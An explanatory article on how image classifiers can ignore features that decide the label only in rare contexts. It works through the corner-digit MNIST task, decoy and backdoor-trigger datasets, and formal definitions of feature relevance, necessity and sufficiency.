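# Testing whether an image classifier relies on features that rarely matter

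## Why ordinary test accuracy can hide what a classifier uses

An image classifier gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "horse" or "sheep". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct labels on images they held back from training. Test accuracy does not show which parts of an image produced the label, and two classifiers with the same accuracy can depend on quite different things.

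The gap between a classifier's test accuracy and what it has learned matters most for features that determine the label only in a rare context. A classifier can ignore such a feature and still score close to 100%. To test whether a classifier has learned the feature, researchers build sets of images in which they control when the feature determines the label.

### How training fits a classifier to examples

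For each image, the network computes one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cow, horse and sheep become probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability as its label.

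Cross-entropy training adjusts the network to give the correct labels high probabilities. The loss on one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) notes that when each image has a single correct label, the loss depends only on this probability. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the image shows a cow. It would be 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01.

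The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the predicted probability for every other class. In the example, the derivatives are −0.335 for cow, 0.245 for horse and 0.090 for sheep, so a small step that lowers the loss raises the cow score and lowers the other two. An algorithm called backpropagation uses these derivatives to calculate how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the scores. The training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over many batches of images.

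The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) stresses that the network receives only images and labels, with no information about what defines each class. The network can therefore use any property of the image that raises the probability of the correct label. Once that probability reaches 0.99, the derivatives are close to zero, whether the network recognized a cow by its shape or by the grass under it.

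### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A feature is any property of an image, from the brightness of one pixel to the colour of a bird's wing. A cue is a part or property of an image that a classifier could use to choose a label. The context of a cue is the rest of the image, which determines whether the cue is relevant to the label. If the cue is in the background, its context includes the object, although many authors use "context" only for the background behind an object.

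Most photographs of cows show the animal on grass, so in a typical training set grass is correlated with the label "cow". Grass is a spurious feature because it should not decide the label, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. The animal's shape does determine the label, so it is a core feature. If a network prefers grass because a green texture is easier to extract than the outline of an animal, grass is also a shortcut. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that researchers use "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, though they tend to use "spurious" for accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" for features that a model easily picks up.

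Which features count as core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses photographs of land birds and water birds as its example. The water behind the birds is spurious if the task is to sort them by their own characteristics, but the classifier should use it if the task is to sort them by habitat.

The cow example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). *Recognition in Terra Incognita* describes how they gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. Their main experiment used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. After training on images from ten sites, a classifier mislabelled 19.06% of test images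 from those sites and 41.04% from nine new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. The background probably explains only part of this increase. Cropping the images to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites. Lighting and camera type can also differ between sites.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five families of vision models recognise everyday objects in usual pairings, such as a skateboard with a person, and in unusual ones, such as a skateboard with a cat. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower for the unusual pairings. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

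### Two opposite errors

A classifier's reliance on a cue is how much its prediction depends on that cue. Over-reliance means using a cue where the classifier should ignore it, such as labeling a horse "cow" because of the grass in the image, and under-reliance means ignoring a cue where the classifier should use it.

The same cue can mislead a model in one context and be essential in another. In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe a self-driving car that can use the speed of the car in the next lane to choose its own. If it copies that car, it may follow it through a red light. But at a pedestrian crossing, the other car's braking may be the only evidence of a pedestrian the system cannot observe directly, so always ignoring the other car's speed is dangerous too. They conclude that it is often unrealistic to sort features permanently into spurious and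 reliable ones, and that the best predictor would first infer the context and then use the features that matter there.

Backgrounds can also help or mislead a classifier. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives two examples from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the full picture "car". It labelled a crop of an apple correctly with 99% confidence, but labelled the full picture "tennis ball". The paper also cites an experiment by Taesiri and others on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong. Some of that success may come from spurious features, since the objects in the test photographs presumably had much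 the same surroundings as those in the training photographs. Even so, it suggests that a classifier loses information when it discards the background.

Most robustness tests measure over-reliance. The tester changes something that shouldn't affect the label, for instance by adding noise or swapping the background, and counts how often the prediction changes or becomes wrong. A classifier that ignores the altered part passes, even if that part sometimes matters. To test for under-reliance, the tester has to make a change that alters the correct label, know the new label, and check that the prediction changes to match. Kim, Glasner and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning*, note that with most datasets, researchers can evaluate a method's robustness but not its sensitivity.

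Training against over-reliance can produce under-reliance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models that were too resistant to small changes still labelled it 3. For 87% of test images, one model was mathematically guaranteed to keep predicting the original label under any change below a set size. On images altered by hand within that size, it agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time. Because these were deliberate attacks, the 12% figure does not measure how often under-reliance occurs in ordinary use, but it does show that a stable prediction can be wrong when a small change alters the correct answer.

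### What the average leaves out

Developers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same regularities. Over-reliance on one of these regularities can then go unnoticed because the test set lacks the images that would expose it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with this arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all work on test images with the original arrangement, so accuracy on those images cannot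 show which rule the network uses. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that the validation images developers use to choose between models often contain the same spurious correlations, so model selection does not remove the problem either.

Under-reliance can also escape notice when a feature is rarely informative, meaning that it decides the label in a small share of the training images in which it appears and is irrelevant in the others. A test set drawn in the same way contains only a few images in which the feature matters. If the feature decides the label in 50 of 10,000 test images, a classifier that ignores it and gets all 50 wrong, but makes no other mistakes, still scores 99.5%.

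Real classifiers also make other mistakes, which make the signal even harder to detect. At about 90% accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images, the score has a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points from the random choice of images. A loss of half a point is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, and overall accuracy doesn't show which images were misclassified. Training also optimises an average, and *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) points out that this can produce a model that performs poorly on rare subclasses.

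Averages can mislead in medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) re-examined a network that finds hip fractures in X-rays. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type. The network had detected only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The last figure reflects about four missed fractures, but both differences were statistically significant.

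Their chest X-ray example is more worrying. The network looked for pneumothorax, air in the chest that can collapse a lung, and 80% of the positive test images showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.87 overall, close to a published result. It scored 0.94 when the image showed a drain, but 0.77 for patients without one, who are untreated and whose lives may be at risk.

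### Why researchers build their own images

To find such failures, a tester has to know whether the cue is present in each image and whether it decides the label. Photographs do not come with that information, so in the X-ray studies a radiologist had to supply it. Such sorting covers only the categories that someone thought to define. Photographs also vary in many ways at once, as in the camera-trap images.

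The maker of a synthetic image sets these facts and so knows them. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto chosen backgrounds at chosen sizes. When the object was in the centre and filled a quarter of the image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 65.87% on the original background to 46.58% on a random one. When the object filled a sixteenth of the image, accuracy fell from 38.62% to 8.71%. The object's size and position stayed the same within each comparison, so the drop is much easier to attribute to the background than the rise in errors at new camera-trap sites is.

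Hermann and colleagues generated datasets from two hidden variables. They chose how reliably each variable indicates the label and how easily a model can extract it. They could then calculate how much an ideal classifier would rely on each variable and measure how much a trained network's reliance differs from that.

Synthetic scenes can also include combinations that photographs lack. Gairola and colleagues found no image with both a toaster and a giraffe among about 117,000 training photographs in COCO, a widely used collection, so they rendered scenes with such pairs. Realistic scenes were harder to control because the image generator sometimes left out objects or added unwanted ones, and only 44.6% of the rendered scenes entered the final set. Simpler images avoid this problem but look less like photographs. Results on them show how a network treats a cue with known properties, but not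 how often real photographs contain that cue.

Kim and colleagues built a simple example, the corner-digit task, by adding a small digit to a corner of some MNIST images. The corner digit has no effect on an image's class when the large central digit is 5 to 9, but it moves the image into a new class when the central digit is 0 to 4. These new classes have far fewer training examples than the others, which is called class imbalance. A model that ignores the corner digit loses half a percentage point of accuracy on an ordinary test set, but it loses a third of its accuracy on a balanced test set, which has equally many examples of every class.

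## How the corner-digit images are built

The corner-digit task starts from the MNIST dataset. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that it has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. The digit is in the middle, and the corners are empty in almost all images, which leaves room for a second, smaller digit.

### The recipe

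Kim and colleagues leave some of the images as they are, with the digit itself as the label. To each of the others they add a small digit: they pick another MNIST digit at random, shrink it and place it in a random corner. Images with a central 5 to 9 keep their label, and the new class for a central 0 to 4 has the number of that digit plus 10. In pseudocode, with three examples:

```
make_example(image, d, add_corner):     # d is the central digit
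    if not add_corner:
        return image, d
    small = shrink(random MNIST digit)
    image = image with small added in a random corner
    if d <= 4:
        return image, d + 10
    return image, d

central 3, empty corners          ->  class 3
central 3, small 8 in a corner    ->  class 13
central 7, small 8 in a corner    ->  class 7
```

The last digit of the class number is always the central digit. If a network reads the central digit correctly and ignores the corners, it labels the plain 3 and the 7 correctly but puts the 3 with a corner digit in class 3 instead of class 13.

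The training set has about 5,000 images in each of classes 0 to 9 and about 50 in each of classes 10 to 14, or roughly 50,250 in all. The 250 or so images in the rare classes are the only training examples in which a corner digit changes the label.

Kim and colleagues do not report how much they shrank the corner digit or what share of the images with a central 5 to 9 received one, so anyone who rebuilds the dataset has to choose both values. The digit's size probably affects how easily a network detects the cue, and the share determines how often the cue is irrelevant.

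### Presence matters, identity does not

The label depends on the central digit and on whether there is a small digit in a corner, but not on which small digit it is or which corner it is in. For example, a 3 with a small 8 and a 3 with a small 1 both belong to class 13. A network can therefore solve the task without identifying the small digit, since it only has to recognize the central digit and detect bright pixels in any of the four corners.

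Replacing a small 8 with a small 1 never changes the correct label, so a network that changes its prediction has over-relied on the small digit. Erasing the small 8 changes the correct label from 13 to 3 if the central digit is 3, but leaves it at 7 if the central digit is 7. Erasing it can therefore expose under-reliance in the first case and over-reliance in the second.

An empty corner also matters when the central digit is 0 to 4, because it separates class 3 from class 13. Central digits 0 to 4 make up about half of the training images, although Kim and colleagues describe the corner digit as informative in a context that occurs rarely. The rare case is such a digit combined with a filled corner. The corners are empty in 25,000 of the 25,250 images where the class depends on them, so the network loses little by treating them as always empty.

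### Checking the 100-in-101 count

Kim and colleagues write that the corner digits are "completely uninformative 100 out of 101 times they appear". That fraction is exact if every training image with a central 5 to 9 has a corner digit. The corner digit is then irrelevant in 25,000 images and decisive in 250, and 25,000/25,250 = 100/101.

Elsewhere they write only that they added a corner digit to "some of the images". That wording fits the assumption, because the 25,000 plain images of 0 to 4 have no corner digit, but it fits lower shares as well. If a share *s* of the 5-to-9 images carries a corner digit, the proportion of corner digits that are irrelevant is

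25,000*s* / (25,000*s* + 250) = 100*s* / (100*s* + 1).

If half of them do, the corner digit is irrelevant 50 times out of 51. The table gives the result for four shares.

| Share of 5-to-9 images with a corner digit | Images where it is irrelevant | Images where it is decisive | Proportion irrelevant | Proportion of images without a corner digit that are in classes 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
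| 100% | 25,000 | 250 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 12,500 | 250 | 98.0% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 250 | 90.9% | 47.4% |
| 1% | 250 | 250 | 50.0% | 49.7% |

The missing detail therefore barely affects the claim that the cue is rarely informative. If the share is above 9%, the corner digit is irrelevant in more than 90% of its appearances.

### A misleading correlation

The share of images with a corner digit matters more because of a side effect of the design. The corner digit is called uninformative because adding or removing it does not change the class of a 7, but it can still be correlated with the class in the training set. If every 5-to-9 image carries a corner digit, 99% of the images with a corner digit belong to classes 5 to 9, and every image without one belongs to classes 0 to 4. The corners alone then predict almost perfectly whether the central digit is in the range 0 to 4 or 5 to 9.

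An image of class 14 might show a carelessly written 4 that looks like a 9, with a small digit in the corner. In the training set, 5,000 images of class 9 have a corner digit and only 50 images of class 14 do, so among these images class 9 is 100 times as common as class 14. A network that has learned these odds will tend to predict 9 when the central shape is ambiguous. The odds are wrong for a balanced test set, where the two classes are equally common.

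A low score on the rare classes can therefore mean either that the network did not use the corner digit or that it used the digit as evidence for the wrong classes. The wrong answers help to distinguish the two. If the network labels images of class 14 as 4, it probably did not use the corner digit. If it labels them as 9, it may have followed the misleading correlation, although it may also have misclassified the central digit. Plain images of 5 to 9 would provide another check, since under this assumption the training set contains none.

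Putting corner digits on fewer of the 5-to-9 images weakens the correlation, as the last column of the table shows. The correlation disappears only when corner digits appear on the same share of images in both groups of central digits, about 1% of each. But the corner digit is then decisive in half of the images where it appears, so it is no longer rarely informative.

When a cue appears at the same rate in every context, the share of its appearances in which it is decisive equals the share of images with a decisive context, which here is about half. To make the cue rarely decisive without the misleading correlation, a builder would have to make the decisive context rare, for example by giving only one training image in a hundred a central digit from 0 to 4. The network would then also have few plain images of those digits to learn from.

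### Marks that a classifier should ignore

Tests for over-reliance often add a mark to images that correlates with the class in training but not in the test set. In these tests, the classifier should ignore the mark in every image.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, used drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. In training they added a square to the top left corner of every fox image and the top right corner of every cat image. A network could then classify the animals by the position of the square alone. They tested the networks on images without squares, where only a network that had learned the head shapes could do well.

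Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built Decoy MNIST by adding a 4-by-4-pixel grey patch to a random corner of each image. In the training set, the patch's brightness was 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so a 3 had a patch of brightness 180. In the test set, the brightness was random. Training on Decoy MNIST instead of ordinary MNIST raised their network's training accuracy from 98% to 99.6% but lowered its test accuracy from 96% to 55%. A network relying on the patch alone would have scored about 10% on the test set, so theirs must have used the central digits as well.

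Removing the mark and randomising it are different tests. When the mark is removed, the prediction depends on how the network responds to its absence. With ten classes, a random mark points to a wrong class nine times out of ten, so it usually conflicts with the digit. A fall in accuracy after randomising is therefore easier to attribute to reliance on the mark than a fall after removal.

Small differences in how the images are built make results hard to compare, even between datasets with the same name. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a Decoy MNIST with a patch in all four corners, on which accuracy fell from 98.7% to 72.5%. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), the decoy is a coloured area beside the digit, and the two randomly swap places. That paper attributes the difference between its results and earlier ones to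 the different construction.

A network that ignores every mark passes a decoy test but fails on classes 10 to 14 of the corner-digit task. From the training set to the test set, a decoy design changes how the mark relates to the label, whereas the corner-digit task keeps the label rule and changes the proportions of the classes.

### Marks that always decide the label

An attacker can train a network to give a chosen label whenever a certain mark, called a backdoor trigger, appears in an image. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this on MNIST with either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They first checked that this corner was dark in all the original images, so that no clean image would contain the trigger by accident. They then added marked copies of randomly chosen training images, with altered labels, to the training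 set.

They tried two label rules. In the single-target attack, they labeled marked images of one digit as another digit, and they ran all 90 possible pairs. In the all-to-all attack, they labeled marked images of each digit *i* as *i* + 1. With the all-to-all rule, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a normal network.

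The trigger is absent from normal images but decides the label whenever it is present, whereas a corner digit appears in many training images and usually doesn't affect the label. The all-to-all rule resembles the rule for central digits 0 to 4, because the network has to combine the mark with the digit to find the new label. The rules differ for central digits 5 to 9, where the corner digit should have no effect.

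The corner-digit rule most closely resembles a class-specific backdoor. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) distinguishes class-agnostic triggers, which change the network's prediction for images of any class, from class-specific ones, which work only on images from certain classes. A corner digit behaves like a class-specific trigger that works on central digits 0 to 4. Unlike in a backdoor attack, however, the new label is correct, so a network that doesn't respond to the trigger makes an error.

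In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) studied a pattern that is rare like a trigger but irrelevant like a decoy. They added it to between 1 and 5,000 training images of a single class and left the labels unchanged. When the pattern was strong random noise, adding it to three images out of 50,000 or more was enough to make networks noticeably more likely to predict that class when the pattern appeared.

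Rarity alone therefore does not prevent a network from learning a cue. Yang and colleagues' pattern never appeared in any other class, so no training image paired it with a different label. The 250 decisive corner digits far outnumber the three images with that pattern, but up to 25,000 other corner digits leave the label unchanged. Results for rare marks may not carry over to a cue that is common but rarely decisive.

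### What a builder can vary

Even a single-pixel cue can be easy to learn. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), each MNIST class had its own pixel at a fixed location, and the network strongly preferred the pixel to the digit when both predicted the label equally well. But Yang and colleagues also found that networks generally learned noise spread over the whole image more readily than small local patterns. Anyone who shrinks the corner digit should therefore check that a network can still detect it, for example by training one on equal numbers of every class.

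The mark's position can be fixed or random. If it is fixed, a network can link a few particular pixels to a class, but if it is random, the network has to recognise the mark wherever it appears. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses both, adding small squares to medical images at either a constant location or random ones. The corner digit falls between the two because it can appear in only four places. In the fox and cat drawings, position is itself the cue, so randomising it would remove the link to the class.

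How often the cue appears and how often it matches the label when it does are separate choices. Yang and colleagues varied the number of marked images. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel's *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) put a coloured square in the upper left corner of every image in one version of its dataset, which showed items of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The colour matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Even at 50%, a standard network did better after training when given only the square than when given only the clothing.

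A cue's strength can be varied independently of how often it matches the label. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over photographs of objects and varied both how visible it was and how often it matched the object's class. On test images where texture and object disagreed, classifiers' accuracy fell from 56.9% when the texture had matched at chance level in training to 11.4% when it had always matched. The ordering was the same at all four texture strengths they tried, from 15% to 50%.

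The corner-digit task has ten central digits but only two contexts, because the rule treats 0 to 4 alike and 5 to 9 alike. A builder could add contexts by giving more groups of digits their own rules, or change how common each context is. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a task with two equally common contexts. Each image has three layers, with a digit in the first that never affects the label, an even digit in the second, and an odd digit in the third. The even and odd digits appear on the same side of the image, left or right with equal probability. The label is the even digit if they are on the right and the odd digit if they are on the left. A network that always read the even digit would be correct only half the time, so an ordinary test set would expose the error.

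The label rule can also change. In an exclusive-or rule, the label depends on whether two cues agree. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built such a task in *XAI-TRIS* from a T-shaped and an L-shaped block, each of which brightened or darkened the background. Images in which both shapes had the same effect formed one class, and the rest formed the other. The four combinations were equally common, so a classifier that ignored either shape could do no better than chance.

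This rule would resemble the corner-digit task if a dark L were rare. Suppose the L is dark in only 1% of training images, and the T is bright in half of the images regardless of the L's brightness. A classifier that ignores the L would score 99% on an ordinary test set, but only 50% on one with equal numbers of all four combinations. A dark L would not favour either class, which avoids the misleading correlation of the corner digit. But it would reverse the label every time it appeared, so in that respect it would be closer to an all-to-all trigger than to a rarely informative cue.

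## Irrelevant, contextual and necessary features

The corner digit and the dark L of the exclusive-or task both change the label in only a small share of the training images. A corner digit rules out classes 0 to 4 on its own, whereas a dark L favours neither class without the T. Researchers have proposed several definitions that capture such differences. Some compare probabilities within a dataset, and others concern how the label would change if someone altered the cue. The choice of definition matters because a remedy that suits an irrelevant cue can do harm when the cue sometimes decides the label.

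### Strong and weak relevance

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, defined two degrees of relevance to work out which features a learning algorithm should receive. Let X be one feature, S all the other features and Y the label. X is strongly relevant if there are values x, s and y, with x and s occurring together at least sometimes, for which

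p(Y = y | X = x, S = s) ≠ p(Y = y | S = s).

X then adds information even for a learner that has every other feature. X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but the inequality holds for some smaller set of the other features, possibly the empty set. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant.

Their example has five yes-or-no features. X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, and the label is 1 exactly when X1 and X2 differ. X1 is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because a learner needs one of them but not both. X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

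Spurious features are often weakly relevant. If an animal's shape determines whether the label is "cow", the grass helps only a classifier that has not extracted the shape. John and colleagues also found that such a feature can reduce accuracy. In one of their artificial datasets, four features determined the label, and a fifth matched it only 75% of the time. The decision-tree program C4.5 put the fifth feature at the top of its tree and had an error rate of 18.8%. With a search procedure that dropped features one at a time, the error rate fell to 0%.

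Suppose the features of a corner-digit image are the central digit and whether there is a corner digit. Only about 1% of the training images with a central 3 belong to class 13, but all of those with a corner digit do. The corner digit is therefore strongly relevant. One such combination of values is enough to satisfy the definition, so a cue is strongly relevant whether it determines the label once in 101 appearances or every time.

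The result also depends on how the tester divides the image into features. If the features are single pixels, each corner pixel is probably only weakly relevant, because the pixels around it already reveal the small digit.

### Features that help only in combination

Strong relevance does not show whether a feature is useful by itself. Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, therefore counts how many other features a learner must know before X changes the probability of any label. For a primary feature the number is zero, so for some x and y

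p(Y = y | X = x) ≠ p(Y = y).

For a contextual feature, the two sides are equal for every x and y, but X is informative when combined with at least one other feature. An irrelevant feature is uninformative in every combination.

His example is a program that classifies spoken vowels. The sound spectrum is primary. The speaker's accent is contextual, because it gives no information about which vowel the speaker produced but affects how the program should interpret the spectrum. The colour of the speaker's hair is irrelevant.

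Turney also gives a table of probabilities for three yes-or-no features, in which label 1 has a probability of 0.50 overall. Adding up the entries shows that the probability of label 1 is 0.22/0.50 = 0.44 when X1 is 1, so X1 is primary. The probability is 0.50 whether X2 is 0 or 1, so X2 is not primary. But among cases where X1 is 1, the probability is 0.16/0.30 = 0.53 if X2 is 1 and 0.06/0.20 = 0.30 if X2 is 0, so X2 is contextual. X3 makes no difference for any values of X1 and X2.

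By this definition the corner digit is primary, even though its effect depends on the context. About 10% of all training images belong to class 3, but none of those with a corner digit do. The corner digit is primary for any class proportions, because classes 0 to 4 never have a corner digit and classes 10 to 14 always do. In a balanced test set, for example, class 3 makes up 1 in 15 of all images but none of those with a corner digit. *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features*, a survey of learning strategies, uses "contextual" more loosely, for features in a diagnosis task that "typically" have no influence in isolation.

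A cue is strictly contextual only if each label is equally common among images with and without it. The exclusive-or rule makes this possible. In the table below, the label is 1 when the context and the cue differ. The last two columns give each row's share of images when the cue is present in half of all images and when it is present in 1%.

| Context | Cue | Label | Share if the cue is common | Share if the cue is rare |
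|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 49.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.5% |

In both columns, half of the images with the cue have label 1, as do half of all images, so the cue alone is useless for predicting the label. Together, the cue and the context determine it. The context alone is also useless when the cue is common, but when the cue is rare, the context alone gives the right label in 99% of images. The context then becomes primary while the cue remains contextual, as in the task with the rare dark L.

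A feature is strictly contextual only when the probabilities balance exactly. If the cue is common and the context is 1 in 60% of images instead of half, only 40% of images with the cue have label 1, compared with 50% overall, so the cue becomes primary. Turney adds that random variation in any finite sample is likely to make every feature look primary. A tester therefore has to set a threshold below which differences in probability are ignored.

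### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Relevance and context are properties of a probability distribution, so they cannot reveal whether a cue affects the label or only accompanies it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turned to two quantities from the theory of causation. Both involve a counterfactual label, the one an example would have if someone changed the cue and left the rest alone. Writing Y(X = x) for the label after someone sets X to x, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) in a context s are

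PN = p(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, S = s, Y = y)

PS = p(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, S = s, Y ≠ y).

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that replacing the cue would change the label of an example that has the cue and the label y. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the cue would produce y in an example that has neither.

The two main examples come from film reviews. The word "Titanic" may be correlated with praise because a dataset contains many good reviews of famous films. Replacing the title with another does not change a review's sentiment, and adding it to a bad review does not make the review good, so its probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both essentially zero. The word "not" has a high PN because deleting it often reverses the sentiment. Its PS is low because adding it to a review does not reliably make the review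 negative, as "not bad" shows.

Joshi and colleagues call 1 − PS the spuriousness of a feature. By that measure, the irrelevant feature "Titanic" and the necessary feature "not" are both spurious. This is broader than the usual meaning of "spurious", since "not" should affect the label. They concede that the definition may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of almost any word.

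For the corner digit, both probabilities follow from the label rule:

| Central digit | Label y | PN of the corner digit | PS of the corner digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | undefined |
| 7 | 13 | undefined | 0 |

Two entries are undefined because they would require impossible images. For example, the PS for label 7 would need an image with a central 7 that is not in class 7.

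Joshi and colleagues also average over contexts. For class 13, the corner digit's average PN is 1, because every image in that class has a central 3. Its average PS is the share of images without a corner digit that have a central 3. This is 20% if every training image of 5 to 9 has a corner digit, and about 10% if only 1% of them do. The corner digit is therefore necessary but insufficient for class 13, like "not". It is irrelevant to class 7, like "Titanic", because its PN and average PS there are both zero.

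Averaging within a class hides how rarely the corner digit matters. Over all its appearances in the training set, erasing it has only a 1 in 101 probability of changing the label, by Kim and colleagues' count. A rarely informative feature can thus be defined as one whose PN is high in some contexts but close to zero when averaged over all its appearances.

Negation does not fit this description. To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues masked a feature in a random sample of 20 examples, used a language model to fill the gap with something else and labelled the results themselves. They obtained 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between two sentences and 0 for an added punctuation mark. Negation and overlap therefore usually matter when they appear. A sample of 20 is also too small to identify a feature that is rarely informative. If only 1 in 101 corner-digit images were decisive, a random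 sample of 20 would contain no decisive image 82% of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) describes a later training method that gives more weight to features that are probably both necessary and sufficient. This should favour features that cause the label over those that only correlate with it. But a feature that matters in only a few contexts may have a low score when averaged over all of them, so such a method could also suppress it.

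### What balancing and deletion do to a necessary feature

A feature can be necessary even if it is not sufficient to determine the class. If someone erases every corner digit, no classifier can tell class 3 from class 13. The same happens if the images are intact but the network discards the information about the corners from its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input before choosing a label. Erasing an irrelevant mark does not make the classes harder to distinguish.

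Joshi and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2022 on natural language inference, where a program decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They used the language model RoBERTa-large and MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For an irrelevant cue, they added "!!" to the second sentence in 25% of the examples, so that 90% of the examples with "!!" were labelled "neutral". For a necessary cue, they used the overlap in words between the two sentences. Pairs with high overlap tend to be implications in MNLI, but changing one shared word can remove the implication. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The actor paid the guard".

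A common remedy is to balance the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. They divided the examples by whether "!!" was present, and separately by whether more than 80% or less than 20% of the words in the second sentence also occurred in the first. Within each group, they discarded examples until all labels were equally common. They then trained a model on one group and tested it on both. Accuracy was about the same in the two groups for "!!" but differed widely for word overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially those labeled "implies".

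Their explanation is that a necessary feature works together with other features, which differ between the groups. With high overlap, a model may need to know that "the whole week" means the same as "the entire week". With low overlap, it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. Balancing removes the correlation but does not supply that knowledge. However, some of the contrast between "!!" and overlap may come from how the groups were constructed and not from the difference in PN. The researchers added "!!" themselves, so the groups with and without it were otherwise similar, whereas pairs with high and low overlap differ naturally in many ways.

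Another remedy deletes the feature from the representation. The researchers used iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the feature from the representation, removes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, the classifiers could no longer predict word overlap well. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs whose label was not "implies", and by less over all examples. Deleting "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. Since the representation had 1,024 dimensions, 300 rounds may have removed other useful information along with the overlap, so the size of the drop doesn't reliably measure how much the model needed that feature.

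A synthetic task gave the researchers more control. Each input was a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. In one version, the label was 1 if the first two symbols were identical, and the symbol 2 had no effect on it. In the other version, a 2 in the sequence reversed that label (an exclusive-or rule). The researchers varied how strongly the presence of a 2 correlated with the label in training, trained a small recurrent network on each dataset, and measured how easily a linear classifier could detect the 2 from the network's representation.

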